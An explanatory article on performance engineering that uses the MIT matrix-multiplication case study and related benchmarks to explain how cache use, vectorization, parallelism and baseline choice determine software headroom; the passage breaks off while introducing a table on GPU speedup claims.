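# Performance Engineering Headroom and Accumulated Software Inefficiency

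## What decides how fast a program runs

Performance engineering means restructuring a program so that it does the same task faster on given hardware. It matters because many programs use only a small part of what their hardware could deliver. In one much-quoted demonstration, a series of changes made a program that multiplies two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) about 50,000 times as fast on the same computer. For decades, programmers had little reason to pursue such gains because the next processor would speed up their programs anyway, but that stopped being true in the mid-2000s. Since then, computer scientists have argued about how much faster existing software could run, what caused the inefficiency, and whether removing it counts as progress in algorithms.

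### Task, algorithm and implementation

A task specifies the result a program must produce from a given input, such as putting a list of numbers in ascending order. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for doing a task, and there are dozens for sorting. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its place among the items before it. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the sorted halves. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, moves smaller items to one side and larger items to the other, then repeats the process on each side.

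An implementation is an actual program, such as quicksort written in a particular language for a particular kind of processor. Implementations of the same algorithm can differ greatly in speed. *Vectorized and performance-portable Quicksort* (Blacher, Giesen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of quicksort built around special processor instructions that runs 9 to 20 times as fast as the sort in a widely used standard library, which is also built on quicksort.

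Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. The number grows as n² for insertion sort and as n log n for merge sort, where log n (base 2) is roughly the number of times one can halve the list before single items remain. Chemeketa's textbook page *Merge Sort Compared* gives the two values at n = 1,000 as 1,000,000 and 9,966, a ratio of about 100. At n = 1,000,000 they are a trillion and about 20 million, a ratio of about 50,000. A change that slows this growth is called an asymptotic improvement, and its advantage increases as the input grows.

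The formulas leave out the constant factor, the multiplier on running time that does not depend on input size. A lecture page from WSU (Washington State University) shows its effect by comparing an efficient insertion sort, which takes 2n² instructions on a supercomputer, with an inefficient merge sort on a personal computer one hundredth as fast. To sort a million numbers, the supercomputer needs 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours, and the personal computer needs 1,000 seconds. At a million instructions per second, the personal computer executes a billion instructions in that time, or about 50 n log n. The merge sort therefore finishes first even though its constant factor is 25 times larger.

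On short lists, the constant factor matters more than the growth rate. On the same machine, the two programs take equal time when 2n² equals 50 n log n, which happens near n = 190, and insertion sort is faster on shorter lists. The usual C++ standard-library sort therefore switches to insertion sort for pieces under 16 items, according to *CAFS* (2026), a paper on sorting integers. Blacher and colleagues sort pieces of up to 256 items with a method whose step count grows faster than n log n, because its constant factor is very low.

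Faster hardware does not make up for an algorithm whose running time grows too quickly with the size of the problem. Princeton's lecture slides *4.1 Performance, 4.2 Sorting and Searching* give the example of a computer ten times as fast as the old one. It probably also has ten times the memory, so its owner gives it a problem ten times as big. An n² algorithm then has a hundred times the work to do and takes ten times as long as before. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, two long-serving Google engineers, rank asymptotic improvements as the most important source of speed in their tuning guide, *Performance Hints* (2023), but add that such opportunities are rare in code that has been stable for some time. The remaining room for improvement in such code is mostly in the constant factor, which depends mostly on how the program uses the hardware.

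### Interpreted and compiled programs

A processor executes only machine instructions, such as "add these two numbers" or "copy this value from memory". Programmers write in languages that people can read, so their code needs a compiler or an interpreter to run. A compiler, such as those used for C, turns the program into machine instructions before it runs. An interpreter is a program that reads the source program one statement at a time, works out what each statement means, carries it out and updates its record of the program's state.

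Python is slow mainly because it normally runs through an interpreter, according to Charles Leiserson in *Introduction and Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT performance engineering course. For every statement, the interpreter repeats in software a cycle that the hardware performs much faster for compiled code. Java falls between Python and fully compiled languages. Its runtime system starts by interpreting the program, counts how often each part runs, and compiles the busy parts into machine instructions during execution (just-in-time compilation). Programmers accept the slowdown from interpretation because it makes a language more flexible and easier to program in. The slowdown is a constant factor, so merge sort in Python is still faster than insertion sort in C once the list is long enough.

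### Cores, vector instructions and peak

A processor works in clock cycles, a few billion per second. Modern chips contain several cores, each able to run its own stream of instructions, but a program gains from the extra cores only if someone has divided its work into parts that can run at the same time.

Each core can also work in parallel internally by using vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Using them is called vectorization, and it saves time partly by reducing overhead. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (McKenney, 2017), a book on programming multicore machines, gives the example of multiplying two lists of numbers element by element. In addition to multiplying, an ordinary loop must repeatedly decode its instructions, advance a counter, test the counter and jump back to the top. A vector instruction spreads this overhead across several elements.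 The fast quicksort gets much of its speed from vectorization. Its widest instructions work on 512 bits, or sixteen 32-bit numbers, so it compares sixteen items with the pivot at once.

Engineers state the speed of numerical work in FLOP/s. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of non-integer numbers, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. The peak of a machine is the most FLOP/s it could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Leiserson works it out for a server with two chips of nine cores each, running at 2.9 billion cycles per second, where each core can complete 16 operations per cycle by using vector instructions that multiply and add in one step:

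2.9 billion × 18 cores × 16 operations ≈ 835 billion FLOP/s

Leiserson gives the server's peak as 836 billion FLOP/s, but a program can easily fail to use most of that capacity. One that runs on a single core and completes one operation per cycle reaches 2.9 billion FLOP/s, which is 1/288 of peak, or about 0.35%. On newer processors, the unused share can be even larger. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) describes the LX2, a Chinese processor with 304 cores that run at only 1.55 billion cycles per second and a peak of 60.3 trillion FLOP/s. That is 128 operations per core per cycle, eight times the figure for Leiserson's server.

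Utilization is the share of peak that a program achieves, and it varies greatly with the task. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen built from LX2 processors, has a peak of 2.736 quintillion FLOP/s. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it reached about 80% of that on High Performance Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large, dense system of linear equations. On HPCG, a benchmark designed around the data-heavy patterns of many real applications, it reached 22 quadrillion FLOP/s, which was only 0.8% of peak but still the highest score in the ranking. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that it still led both rankings in November with the same scores.

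### Why fetching data costs more than arithmetic

The hundredfold drop between those two benchmarks comes largely from memory. A program's data sits in main memory, outside the cores, and an arithmetic unit must wait for it to arrive. Dean and Ghemawat estimate that one reference to main memory takes roughly 50 nanoseconds. In that time, a core in Leiserson's server goes through 145 cycles, enough for about 2,300 floating-point operations.

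Main memory is slow to reach partly because of distance. McKenney calculates that at 1.8 billion cycles per second, light in a vacuum could make a round trip of only about 8 centimeters in one cycle, and signals in silicon travel three to thirty times more slowly. Designers therefore put small, fast memories called caches on the processor to hold recently used data. Each level of cache is larger and slower than the one before. Leiserson's server has 32 kilobytes of data cache at the first level, 256 kilobytes at the second and 25 megabytes at the third, plus 60 gigabytes of main memory. Dean and Ghemawat give 3 nanoseconds for a reference to the second-level cache and 0.5 for one to the first, which is about a hundred times faster than main memory.

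Because of caches, the order in which a program reads memory affects its speed. The hardware moves data in fixed-size blocks called cache lines. On Leiserson's server, each line is 64 bytes, enough for eight 64-bit numbers. A program that reads numbers in the order they are stored uses all eight, while one that jumps around in memory may use only one from each line.

A count of steps misses all this because the usual machine model (the simplified computer assumed when an algorithm's steps are counted) treats every memory access as taking the same time. In *Performance Tip of the Week #83*, a note for Google's programmers, Kennelly (2024) timed lookups in a hash table, a data structure designed so that finding an item takes the same number of steps however many items there are. Each lookup took seven memory reads whether the table held 512 bytes of data or 40 megabytes, but the time rose from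 72 cycles to 546. Kennelly also reports that processors across Google's computers spend 40–50% of their time waiting for data from caches or main memory.

Like delay, memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, limits how fast a program runs. Blacher and colleagues found that the partition step of their quicksort ran two to three times as fast on data already in cache as on large amounts of data in main memory. When they ran many sorts side by side, total throughput stopped rising once 40% of the cores were busy. Data movement also limits specialized chips for neural networks. *CANN Bench* (2026) calculates the shortest possible running time for 1,060 test cases of kernels, the small routines in which a program spends much of its time. Data movement determines this time in 63% of the cases, and arithmetic determines it in the rest.

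Dean and Ghemawat show how these delays add up by estimating the time to quicksort a billion 4-byte numbers on one core. Quicksort makes about 30 passes over the 4 gigabytes of data, which take 7.5 seconds at 16 gigabytes per second. The processor also guesses how each comparison will turn out so that it can start on the next instructions early, and on random data it guesses wrong about half the time. Fifteen billion wrong guesses at 5 nanoseconds each add 75 seconds, for a total of 82.5. This rough estimate probably overstates the effect of wrong guesses. It implies that removing them would make sorting eleven times faster, whereas *CAFS* reports a speedup of 1.5 to 3 times from a quicksort that avoids them. That speedup comes with no change in how the step count grows.

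### Moore's law and the multicore turn

Programmers could ignore much of this for a long time. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, or about 40% growth a year, which is the pace people usually mean by Moore's law. The law describes transistor counts, but processors also got faster. Smaller transistors switch faster, and as long as a pattern called Dennard scaling held, they also used less power, so manufacturers could raise the clock speed with each generation. Designers used the additional transistors to build circuitry that found which instructions in an ordinary program could run at the same time.

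Processor performance rose by 40–50% a year for about three decades, according to the Microsoft Research report *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2008). That compounds to a factor of 29 to 58 over ten years. Intel's 8080 of 1974 had 4,500 transistors and ran at 2 million cycles per second; its Core 2 Duo of 2006 had 291 million and ran at 2.93 billion. Every existing program ran faster without being changed, but according to Wirth's law, the saying that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster, users saw little of the gain.

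Clock speeds levelled off around 2004, at between 2 and 4 billion cycles per second. Transistors kept shrinking, but they leaked current even when idle, and chips were reaching the limit of how much heat they could get rid of. There was also less and less hidden parallelism left to find in ordinary programs, as Larus notes. Manufacturers instead used the new transistors to put more cores on each chip.

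More cores speed up only programs written to use them, and even then the cores must coordinate, which can cancel the gain. McKenney gives the example of an older AMD machine on which one safe update of a value shared by two processors took about 300 nanoseconds. If each processor does 300 nanoseconds of useful work between updates, it spends half its time on coordination, so the two together are no faster than one working alone.

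### Headroom

Headroom is the ratio of the speed a task could reach on given hardware to the current program's speed. A program that takes 60 seconds for a task it could finish in 3 has a headroom of 20.

The difficult part is knowing what "could reach" means. One approach is to calculate a floor under the running time from the hardware's specifications. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, use this formula:

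shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

One of their examples moves 126 megabytes and does 427 operations per byte. Moving the data takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's 8 trillion bytes per second, and the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so the minimum running time is 0.06 milliseconds. When arithmetic is the limit, as it is here, headroom is the inverse of utilization. But a program limited by data movement can have very low utilization and almost no headroom, so LineShine's 0.8% utilization does not mean that its HPCG program could run 125 times faster.

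The floor assumes a fixed number of operations, so a method that needs fewer could beat it. Lin and colleagues treat any program that beats the floor as a reason to check both the program and the calculation.

A speedup compares a program with another program, the baseline, rather than with the floor, so a slow baseline produces a large speedup. Lin and colleagues plotted the speedup of a set of kernels over simple reference versions against their remaining distance from the floor, and found almost no correlation (0.10). A kernel could be ten times as fast as its reference and still more than ten times slower than the hardware allowed.

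Often nobody has calculated a floor for a task, so we use the fastest known program instead. This gives a minimum for the headroom, since someone may yet write a faster program. Measurements by Blacher and colleagues show how much this figure varies. Each entry below is the speed of their quicksort divided by the speed of another sorting program, on one core with a million random numbers.

| Baseline | Machine | 32-bit integers | 64-bit integers |
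| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heapsort (another n log n algorithm) | Intel Xeon | 41 | 21 |
| Standard library sort | Intel Xeon | 20 | 9.6 |
| ips4o (a leading research sort) | Intel Xeon | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Standard library sort | Apple M1 Max | 6.6 | 3.1 |

The standard library sort has a headroom of at least 20 on the Intel chip and at least 6.6 on the Apple one, whose vector instructions handle 128 bits at a time instead of 512. Using numbers with twice as many bits halves the advantage, because half as many fit into each instruction. The fast quicksort handles only numbers of up to 128 bits, while the standard library accepts any comparison rule, such as surname first and then date of birth. Programs that need such a rule cannot get the factor of 20. At Google, however, a survey of calls to the standard sort found that sorts of plain numbers took twice as much processor time as all other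 sorts combined. A headroom figure has a definite meaning only for a specified task, machine and baseline.

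## One matrix multiplication made 50,000 times faster

The program behind the factor of 50,000 multiplies two square matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Leiserson uses it as the opening example of MIT's performance engineering course. To get the entry in row i and column j of the result, C, the program goes along row i of A and down column j of B, multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds up the products:

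c_ij = a_i1 × b_1j + a_i2 × b_2j + … + a_in × b_nj

Each of the n² entries in C takes n multiplications and n additions. With n = 4,096 = 2¹², every version of the program therefore does 2n³ = 2³⁷ operations, or about 137 billion. The server's peak is 836 billion FLOP/s, so the arithmetic alone takes at least 0.164 seconds. The first version, three nested loops in Python, took almost six hours.

The times below come from *Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk* (Schardl, 2024), slides by one of the course's former lecturers. The last column, calculated using the clock rate, shows how many cycles a core spends on each multiplication together with its addition. At peak, that figure would be 0.125.

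| Version | Seconds | Gain over previous version | Speedup over Python | Share of peak | Core cycles per multiply-add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 | 0.001% | 888 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% | 101 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% | 49 |
| Interchanged loops | 178 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.093% | 7.5 |
| Compiler flags | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.30% | 2.3 |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 | 5.4% | 2.3 |
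| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 | 12.6% | 0.99 |
| Compiler vectorization | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23.5% | 0.53 |
| AVX intrinsics | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 41.7% | 0.30 |

### Changing the language

The Python program spends nearly all of its 888 cycles on things other than arithmetic. Algorithmica's *Programming Languages*, a chapter of an online textbook on fast code, reports about 880 cycles for the same three loops on a slower processor. At each step the interpreter looks up the names a, b and c in a table, determines that a is a list, finds the operation for indexing a list, fetches a[i], and determines that this is also a list. It has to do more of these lookups and type checks before it can multiply two numbers.

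The Java and C programs contain practically the same three loops. Just-in-time compilation reduces the time for one multiplication and one addition to 101 cycles in Java, and full compilation reduces it to 49 in C, which is still a lot for two operations.

### Loop order and compiler flags

The three loops run over i (the row of C), j (the column of C) and k (the position along the sum). A programmer can nest them in any of six orders and get the same answer. The first three versions put k innermost. The C language stores a matrix row by row, so as k advances, the program reads A in storage order but jumps down a column of B. Each number in that column lies 32 kilobytes from the previous one, so each jump uses only one of the eight numbers in a cache line.

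Moving j to the innermost position fixes this. The inner loop then runs along a row of B and a row of C while reusing a single number from A. The two orders with j innermost took 178 and 179 seconds, and the two with k innermost took 1,156 and 1,081. With i innermost, the program jumps down columns of both A and C, and the times rose to 3,057 and 3,033 seconds. In a cache simulator, 1.0% of accesses missed the last-level cache with j innermost, about 8% with k and 15.4% with i.

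The 6.5-fold gain may be larger than most matrices would show. The seven unused numbers in each cache line belong to the next seven columns of B, which the program will soon need. If the line is still in the cache by then, little time is lost. Algorithmica's *Matrix Multiplication* reports that reading B by columns took almost no extra time at most matrix sizes. It was much slower at sizes divisible by a large power of two, and n = 1,536 took about three times as long as n = 1,535. A cache can keep a given line in only a few slots, which depend on the line's address, and addresses a large power of two apart share the same slots. The size of the MIT matrices is the worst kind for this, because all 4,096 numbers in a column of B share the same eight slots in the server's first-level cache.

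The next step was to turn on optimization in the C compiler, Clang, which required no changes to the program text. Unoptimized code typically writes intermediate results to memory and reads them back. An optimizing compiler keeps them in registers, the small set of storage slots inside the core, and removes repeated calculations. Clang has numbered optimization levels, and the program took 177.5 seconds at level 0, 66.2 at level 1, 54.6 at level 2 and 55.6 at level 3. Leiserson notes that the extra optimizations meant to make level 3 faster did not help here. Compilers choose their optimizations by rules of thumb. From level 2 upward, Clang also uses some vector instructions automatically, which in this program process two numbers at a time.

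### Eighteen cores

The 54.6-second version of the program still used only one of the machine's 18 cores. The course uses OpenCilk, an extension of the C language for parallel programs, which lets a programmer write "cilk_for" instead of "for" to run the steps of a loop at the same time. The rows of the result matrix do not depend on one another, so the cores can compute different rows without waiting for each other. Changing that one word in the outermost loop made the program 17.97 times as fast on 18 cores, though Schardl warns that it is rarely this easy.

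Parallelizing the wrong loop can make the program slower. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Chen, 2025), a later version of the same lecture, the program took 532 seconds with the innermost loop parallelized, about ten times as long as on a single core. It had to divide up work and collect the results 16.8 million times, each time for only 4,096 multiply-adds. With both the inner and outer loops parallelized, it took 10.6 seconds. The k loop cannot run in parallel this way, because its steps add to the same entries of C and two cores could overwrite each other's sums.

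### The roofline model and tiling

With all cores busy, the program reached 5.4% of peak. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple way to see whether memory or arithmetic limits a program:

highest possible FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" counts only bytes moved between main memory and the caches. The formula is the shortest-time bound from the previous section, expressed as a speed. On a graph with operations per byte along the bottom, the limit slopes upward until it meets the peak and then runs flat, like the outline of a roof.

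One example is a server built on AMD's two-core Opteron X2, with a peak of 17.6 billion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 15 billion bytes per second. A kernel that does half a floating-point operation per byte of memory traffic can reach at most 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 billion FLOP/s, or 43% of peak, however well its arithmetic is optimized. At two operations per byte, memory could support 30 billion FLOP/s, so the processor's peak becomes the limit.

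The parallel loops compute C one row at a time. Each row of C requires one row of A but all of B, so the program makes 16.8 million memory accesses for 33.6 million operations. If every access went to main memory, the program would do 0.25 operations per byte, and the MIT server would need a bandwidth of 3.3 trillion bytes per second to run at peak. A 64 × 64 block of C has as many entries as a row, but computing it requires only 64 rows of A and 64 columns of B, which reduces the number of accesses to 528,384. The program would then do about 7.9 operations per byte, and the server would need only 105 billion bytes per second.

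Programmers call this tiling. The tiled program splits all three matrices into small squares and has six nested loops, three to go through the squares and three to multiply a pair of them. The lecturers found the best size by trial. The program took 6.74 seconds with 4 × 4 tiles, 1.74 seconds with 32 × 32 and 2.13 seconds with 128 × 128. Three 32 × 32 tiles occupy 24 kilobytes and fit together in the 32-kilobyte first-level cache. Tiling reduced misses in the last-level cache by 95%, from 8.6 billion to 416 million.

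The server has three levels of cache, and tiling for each one would take twelve nested loops and three tile sizes to tune. Divide-and-conquer avoids this by cutting each matrix into quarters, which turns one large multiplication into eight of half the size, and then dividing those in the same way. The pieces eventually become small enough to fit in each cache, whatever its size.

The first attempt took 93 seconds, about 50 times as long as the tiled version, despite having very few cache misses. It kept dividing the matrices until it was multiplying single numbers, and each multiplication required a function call. When the lecturers stopped the division at 32 × 32 blocks and used ordinary loops from there, the time dropped to 1.30 seconds, with 64 million last-level cache misses.

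### Vector instructions

By default, Clang had been using only vector instructions that older processors also support. One flag let it use every instruction the server's processors supported, including those that work on four 64-bit numbers at once and one that multiplies and adds in a single step. Another flag let it reorder additions, which can change the rounding of the result. Together, the two flags almost doubled the speed.

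For the last version, the lecturers chose the vector instructions themselves using AVX intrinsics, functions that each correspond to a particular instruction on Intel chips. They also rearranged the matrices in memory and decided by hand which numbers to keep in registers. The program ran in 0.39 seconds, 53,292 times as fast as the Python loops. It still reached only 42% of peak, which leaves room for a further 2.4-fold speedup.

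Leiserson stopped there because the program was already faster than Intel's Math Kernel Library (MKL), which took 0.41 seconds. The comparison favored the MIT program because it assumes that the matrix size is a power of two. MKL accepts any size and, according to Leiserson, is faster at other sizes.

How much each technique gains depends on what the programmer has already done. Algorithmica went through a similar series of optimizations on one core, starting from optimized C and using 32-bit numbers. The final program was about 50 times as fast as the first and reached 75% of the core's limit. Vectorization came before tiling in that series and gave a factor of about 4, and tiling then gave roughly 5, judging by the speeds before and after. In the MIT series, the lecturers dealt with the caches while the cores were still doing arithmetic slowly. Tiling gave a factor of 1.7, and divide-and-conquer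 brought that to 2.3. Faster arithmetic uses up data sooner, so a vectorized program has more to gain from better use of the cache.

Williams and colleagues show this on the roofline as a series of lower ceilings. On the Opteron X2, a program that does not balance its additions and multiplications can reach at most 8.8 billion FLOP/s. If it also fails to use vector instructions or to overlap independent instructions, the ceiling drops to 2.2 billion, an eighth of peak. Memory bandwidth has ceilings too. It falls from 15 to 11 billion bytes per second if the program does not request data ahead of time, and to 4.8 billion if it also keeps data in memory attached to the wrong chip. A programmer can use the ceilings to decide which change to make first.

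### The same program on a newer machine

Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, found a flaw in the case study's timing. Each published time is the best of five runs, but each run restarted the program and multiplied the matrices only once, and the first multiplication after a program starts is slower than later ones. When Schardl had the programs multiply repeatedly, the AVX version still took about 0.39 seconds, but MKL, Intel's library, took about 0.30, which is about 55% of peak performance. MKL was therefore already faster for anyone multiplying more than one pair of matrices. The flaw hardly matters to the 50,000-fold speedup, but it undoes the claim that the AVX version beat MKL. Chen's slides from August 2025 still give the old figure of 0.41 seconds.

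Schardl then moved to a newer server with two 24-core chips running at 3 billion cycles per second. Each core can do 32 operations per cycle, twice as many as before, so the peak is 4,608 billion FLOP/s, or 5.5 times that of the old server. The divide-and-conquer program ran only slightly faster, taking 1.09 seconds instead of 1.30, and its share of peak fell from 12.6% to 2.7%. Its headroom relative to peak grew from about 8 times to about 37 times, though the program was no worse. The hand-tuned AVX version took about 0.12 seconds on the new server, and its share of peak also fell, from 42% to 25%.

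Recompiling recovered little of this. The divide-and-conquer program took 0.88 seconds with 256-bit vector instructions and 0.82 seconds with the new 512-bit ones. Compilers tend to avoid 512-bit instructions because Intel chips of that generation lower their clock speed while running them, which also slows down everything else on the core.

A new version that Schardl vectorized by hand took 0.052 seconds and reached 58% of peak. It was 16 times as fast as the best the compiler had managed. Much of the difference is in how the program uses registers. The compiler's version takes one number from A, multiplies it by a stretch of a row of B and adds the products to a row of C. It loads that part of C from the cache and stores it back every time. Schardl works through a small example with vectors of four numbers and 16 steps of k, in which this method needs 208 loads and stores to compute 16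 entries of C:

16 × (1 from A + 4 from B + 4 from C + 4 back to C) = 208

The hand-written version keeps a 4 × 4 block of C in registers through all 16 steps:

4 from C + 4 back to C + 16 × (4 from A + 1 from B) = 88

On the real machine, each core has 32 vector registers of eight numbers each. The program uses 24 of them for an 8 × 24 block of C, three for B and one for A. The processor's counters showed that loads from the first-level cache fell from 10 billion to 5.3 billion, while total instructions rose from 14 billion to 16.8 billion.

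Halving the loads cannot by itself account for a factor of 16. The new program also copies pieces of A and B into small buffers, in the exact order the inner loop reads them. Schardl found that this copying took a noticeable amount of time once the arithmetic was fast, although in theory it is negligible because it grows with the square of the block size and the arithmetic grows with the cube. To reduce it, he rearranged the whole computation so that the program would refill the buffers less often.

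Schardl also tried to halve the loads again. The program had been loading the numbers of A one at a time and copying each across a whole register. He changed it to load eight at once and use shuffle instructions, which rearrange the numbers inside a register, to produce the other pairings with B. Loads fell from 5.3 billion to 2.5 billion and the number of instructions fell slightly, but the time rose from 0.052 seconds to 0.063. A core sends instructions to its circuits through numbered ports. On this chip, loads use ports 2 and 3, while shuffles can use only port 5, which is also one of the ports for the multiply-add instruction. The change therefore moved work from ports with spare capacity to one that was already busy. On the next generation of Intel chips, port 1 can do some of the shuffling, so the version with shuffles might be faster there.

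Even the ranking of Schardl's program against Intel's MKL depends on how many of the server's cores are in use. On all 48 cores, Schardl's program took 0.052 seconds and the newer version of MKL took 0.061. On the 24 cores of a single chip, MKL was faster, taking 0.082 seconds to the program's 0.092.

New hardware can lower a program's utilization without creating headroom, and the roofline helps to identify when this happens. The Opteron X2's successor, the X4, had four cores instead of two, and each core could do twice as many operations per cycle. Its peak was a little over four times as high, but it used the same socket and had the same memory bandwidth. Williams and colleagues calculate that a program needed about 1 operation per byte to reach peak on the X2 and 4.4 on the X4. A kernel fixed at 1 operation per byte would run no faster on the X4, so its utilization would fall to about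 a quarter, and programmers could not raise it. Matrix multiplication can avoid this limit because larger tiles raise its operations per byte. On the newer MIT server, optimization raised it from 2.7% to 58% of peak, which showed that programmers could use most of the idle capacity.

### How much depends on the starting point

Leiserson told the class that a Python programmer would normally multiply matrices by calling a library routine instead of writing loops. Algorithmica tried this with NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work, and got about 80% of the theoretical limit of one core. Measured against peak, the headroom was about 1.25 with NumPy, compared with about 128,000 for the loops on the MIT server, which did the same task in the same language.

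The speedup is also smaller when measured from C. The MIT program with interchanged loops and compiler flags took 54.6 seconds, so the final version is 140 times as fast, and using all the cores accounts for a factor of 18. In *Optimizing matrix multiplication*, Pitr compiled the plain C loops with full optimization on a different machine and multiplied matrices of the same size in 481 seconds. BLIS, a library of tuned matrix routines, was 187 times as fast, at 2.6 seconds.

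The best-known account of the case study, *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), has different numbers. It is a *Science* article on where computer performance will come from after Moore's law. According to Mytton, in *Paper notes*, the article lists the C version at 47 times the speed of Python and the final version at 62,806 times, compared with 18 and 53,292 in the lectures. The steps after C therefore contribute a factor of about 1,300 in the article and 2,900 in the lectures. The most likely reason is that the article's C program already had some of the improvements that the lectures add later, such as compiler optimization. That would move part of the gain into the C step without changing the total. The article's total is 18% higher, so its Python program must have been slower, its final program faster, or both.

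Leiserson and Chen tell their students not to expect gains of this size elsewhere. Chen calls matrix multiplication an exception and says other programs gain less partly because they have less headroom and better baselines. Matrix multiplication suits the hardware unusually well. Each number in A and B is used in 4,096 multiplications, so keeping it in cache avoids thousands of reads from main memory. The entries of C can be computed in any order on any core, and every step is the same multiply-add, which is the kind of work vector instructions do best. A program that reads each number only once, or in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, has much less room for these optimizations.

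## How large the gap is in other programs

*Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* shows that a single library call captures most of the speedup over Python loops when multiplying two 1,500 × 1,500 matrices on an old two-core laptop. The blog post is by the developers of PyPy, an alternative Python system with just-in-time compilation. Each time below is an average of 50 runs.

| Program | Seconds | Speedup over standard Python |
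| --- | --- | --- |
| Loops in standard Python | 512.6 | 1 |
| Loops in PyPy | 8.17 | 63 |
| Plain loops in C | 2.16 | 237 |
| NumPy | 0.171 | 2,992 |

Measured from the C loops, NumPy's advantage is only 12.7.

Even a baseline of "plain C loops" can vary widely in speed. The laptop's C program took 0.64 nanoseconds per multiply-add, while the first C program in the MIT series took 16.8, or 26 times as long, on a server with a similar clock speed. The MIT program was probably slower because the lecturers had not yet turned on compiler optimization and their matrix size caused many more cache conflicts. Two accurate reports of a speedup "over C" could therefore differ 26-fold just because they started from different C programs.

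Statisticians often start with R, another interpreted language. In *Vector operations for accelerating expensive Bayesian computations* (2020), Warne, Sisson and Drovandi simulated two interacting genes in 8,000 cells over 600 time steps. Their first program went through the cells one at a time and took 35 seconds. They then stored the values for all the cells together, updated them with R's built-in operations on whole lists, and drew all the random numbers in a single call. The new program took 1.3 seconds, a 27-fold gain, because the interpreter did its work once per list instead of once per cell. They also found that vector instructions made compiled single-core programs up to six times as fast.

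### Ordinary and expert C code

Compiled code is a stronger baseline than Python or R. Some programmers use the term "Ninja gap" for how many times faster the best hand-tuned program runs than plain C or C++ code on the same chip. The plain code typically runs on one core, and only a few experts, the "ninjas", can write the tuned version. Across eleven kernels on a six-core Intel processor from 2010, the gap averaged 24x and reached 53x. The kernels included merge sort, image filters, option pricing and a simulation of bodies that attract one another. On an older two-core chip, the gap averaged 7x.

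Both averages are close to the gap expected from the parallel hardware alone. Each core could process four 32-bit numbers at once, so six cores could do 24 operations in the time a plain program did one, and two cores could do eight. Plain code therefore falls further behind whenever manufacturers add cores or widen vector instructions, as the divide-and-conquer matrix program did on the newer MIT server.

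Closing most of this gap did not require an expert programmer. The simulation of attracting bodies uses two nested loops to go through every pair among a million bodies. Doing several steps of the inner loop per pass, which reduces the counting and jumping, made it 1.4 times as fast. Automatic vectorization by the compiler gave another factor of 3.7. Running on six cores gave a factor of only 3.1, because the 16 megabytes of data did not fit in the 12-megabyte cache the cores shared. Tiling then gave a factor of 1.9. Together these steps made the program about 30 times as fast, and the expert version was only 1.1 times as fast as the result.

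Across all the kernels, telling the compiler which loops to vectorize and run in parallel reduced the average gap from 24 to about 3. Closing most of the remaining gap required changes that compilers do not make, such as tiling or a new data layout. For example, a program that stores each body's x, y and z coordinates side by side must collect the x values from scattered places before it can use a vector instruction on them. If it stores all the x values together, one instruction can load several.

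Merge sort needed a different method of merging. An ordinary merge repeatedly compares two items and outputs the smaller, so each step depends on the last. A merging network runs a fixed sequence of comparisons on several items at once. It does more comparisons but was 2.3 times as fast with four-number vectors. After all these changes, the average gap was 1.3.

These kernels were favorable cases because they all contain plenty of independent work and started from code that left most of the chip unused. *Importance of Explicit Vectorization for CPU and GPU Software Performance* (Dickson, Karimi and Hamze, 2010) started from a better baseline, a C++ program that already used several cores and an optimizing compiler. The program simulates thousands of "spins", each either up or down, by repeatedly going through them and deciding at random whether to flip each one. Dickson, Karimi and Hamze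 worked at the quantum computing company D-Wave, where such simulations took months on thousands of computers.

They first removed branches that the processor often guessed wrong, simplified the data layout and removed repeated calculations. They also replaced the exponential function, which took about 83 cycles, with an approximation that took 4. These changes made the program 2.9 to 3.75 times as fast, depending on the number of cores. They then reordered the spins so that one vector instruction could update four of them, which multiplied the speed by about 3.1. Together, the changes made the program 9 to 12 times as fast. The new program on one core was 1.8 times as fast as the old one on all four.

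A compiler could not safely have made some of these changes, because they alter the program's output. The vectorized random number generator, for instance, runs four generators side by side, so it produces a different sequence. That sequence is just as useful for the simulation, but a compiler cannot determine that. The approximate exponential slightly changes the probability of each flip, so a strict reader could object that the faster program no longer does quite the same task.

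The programming took about two weeks. The basic changes other than the approximation took less than a day, the approximation took three days, and the vectorized version, written directly in machine instructions, took a week.

### Inflated claims for graphics processors

Slow baselines were common in early research on running general programs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that contain many simple arithmetic units. By 2010, researchers had published claims that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times as fast as ordinary processors (CPUs). *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) tested these claims by running 14 kernels on an Nvidia GTX280 GPU and a four-core Intel Core i7 CPU, using either the best existing code or code tuned for each chip. The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average. The table compares some of the paper's results with earlier claims for the same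 kinds of kernel.

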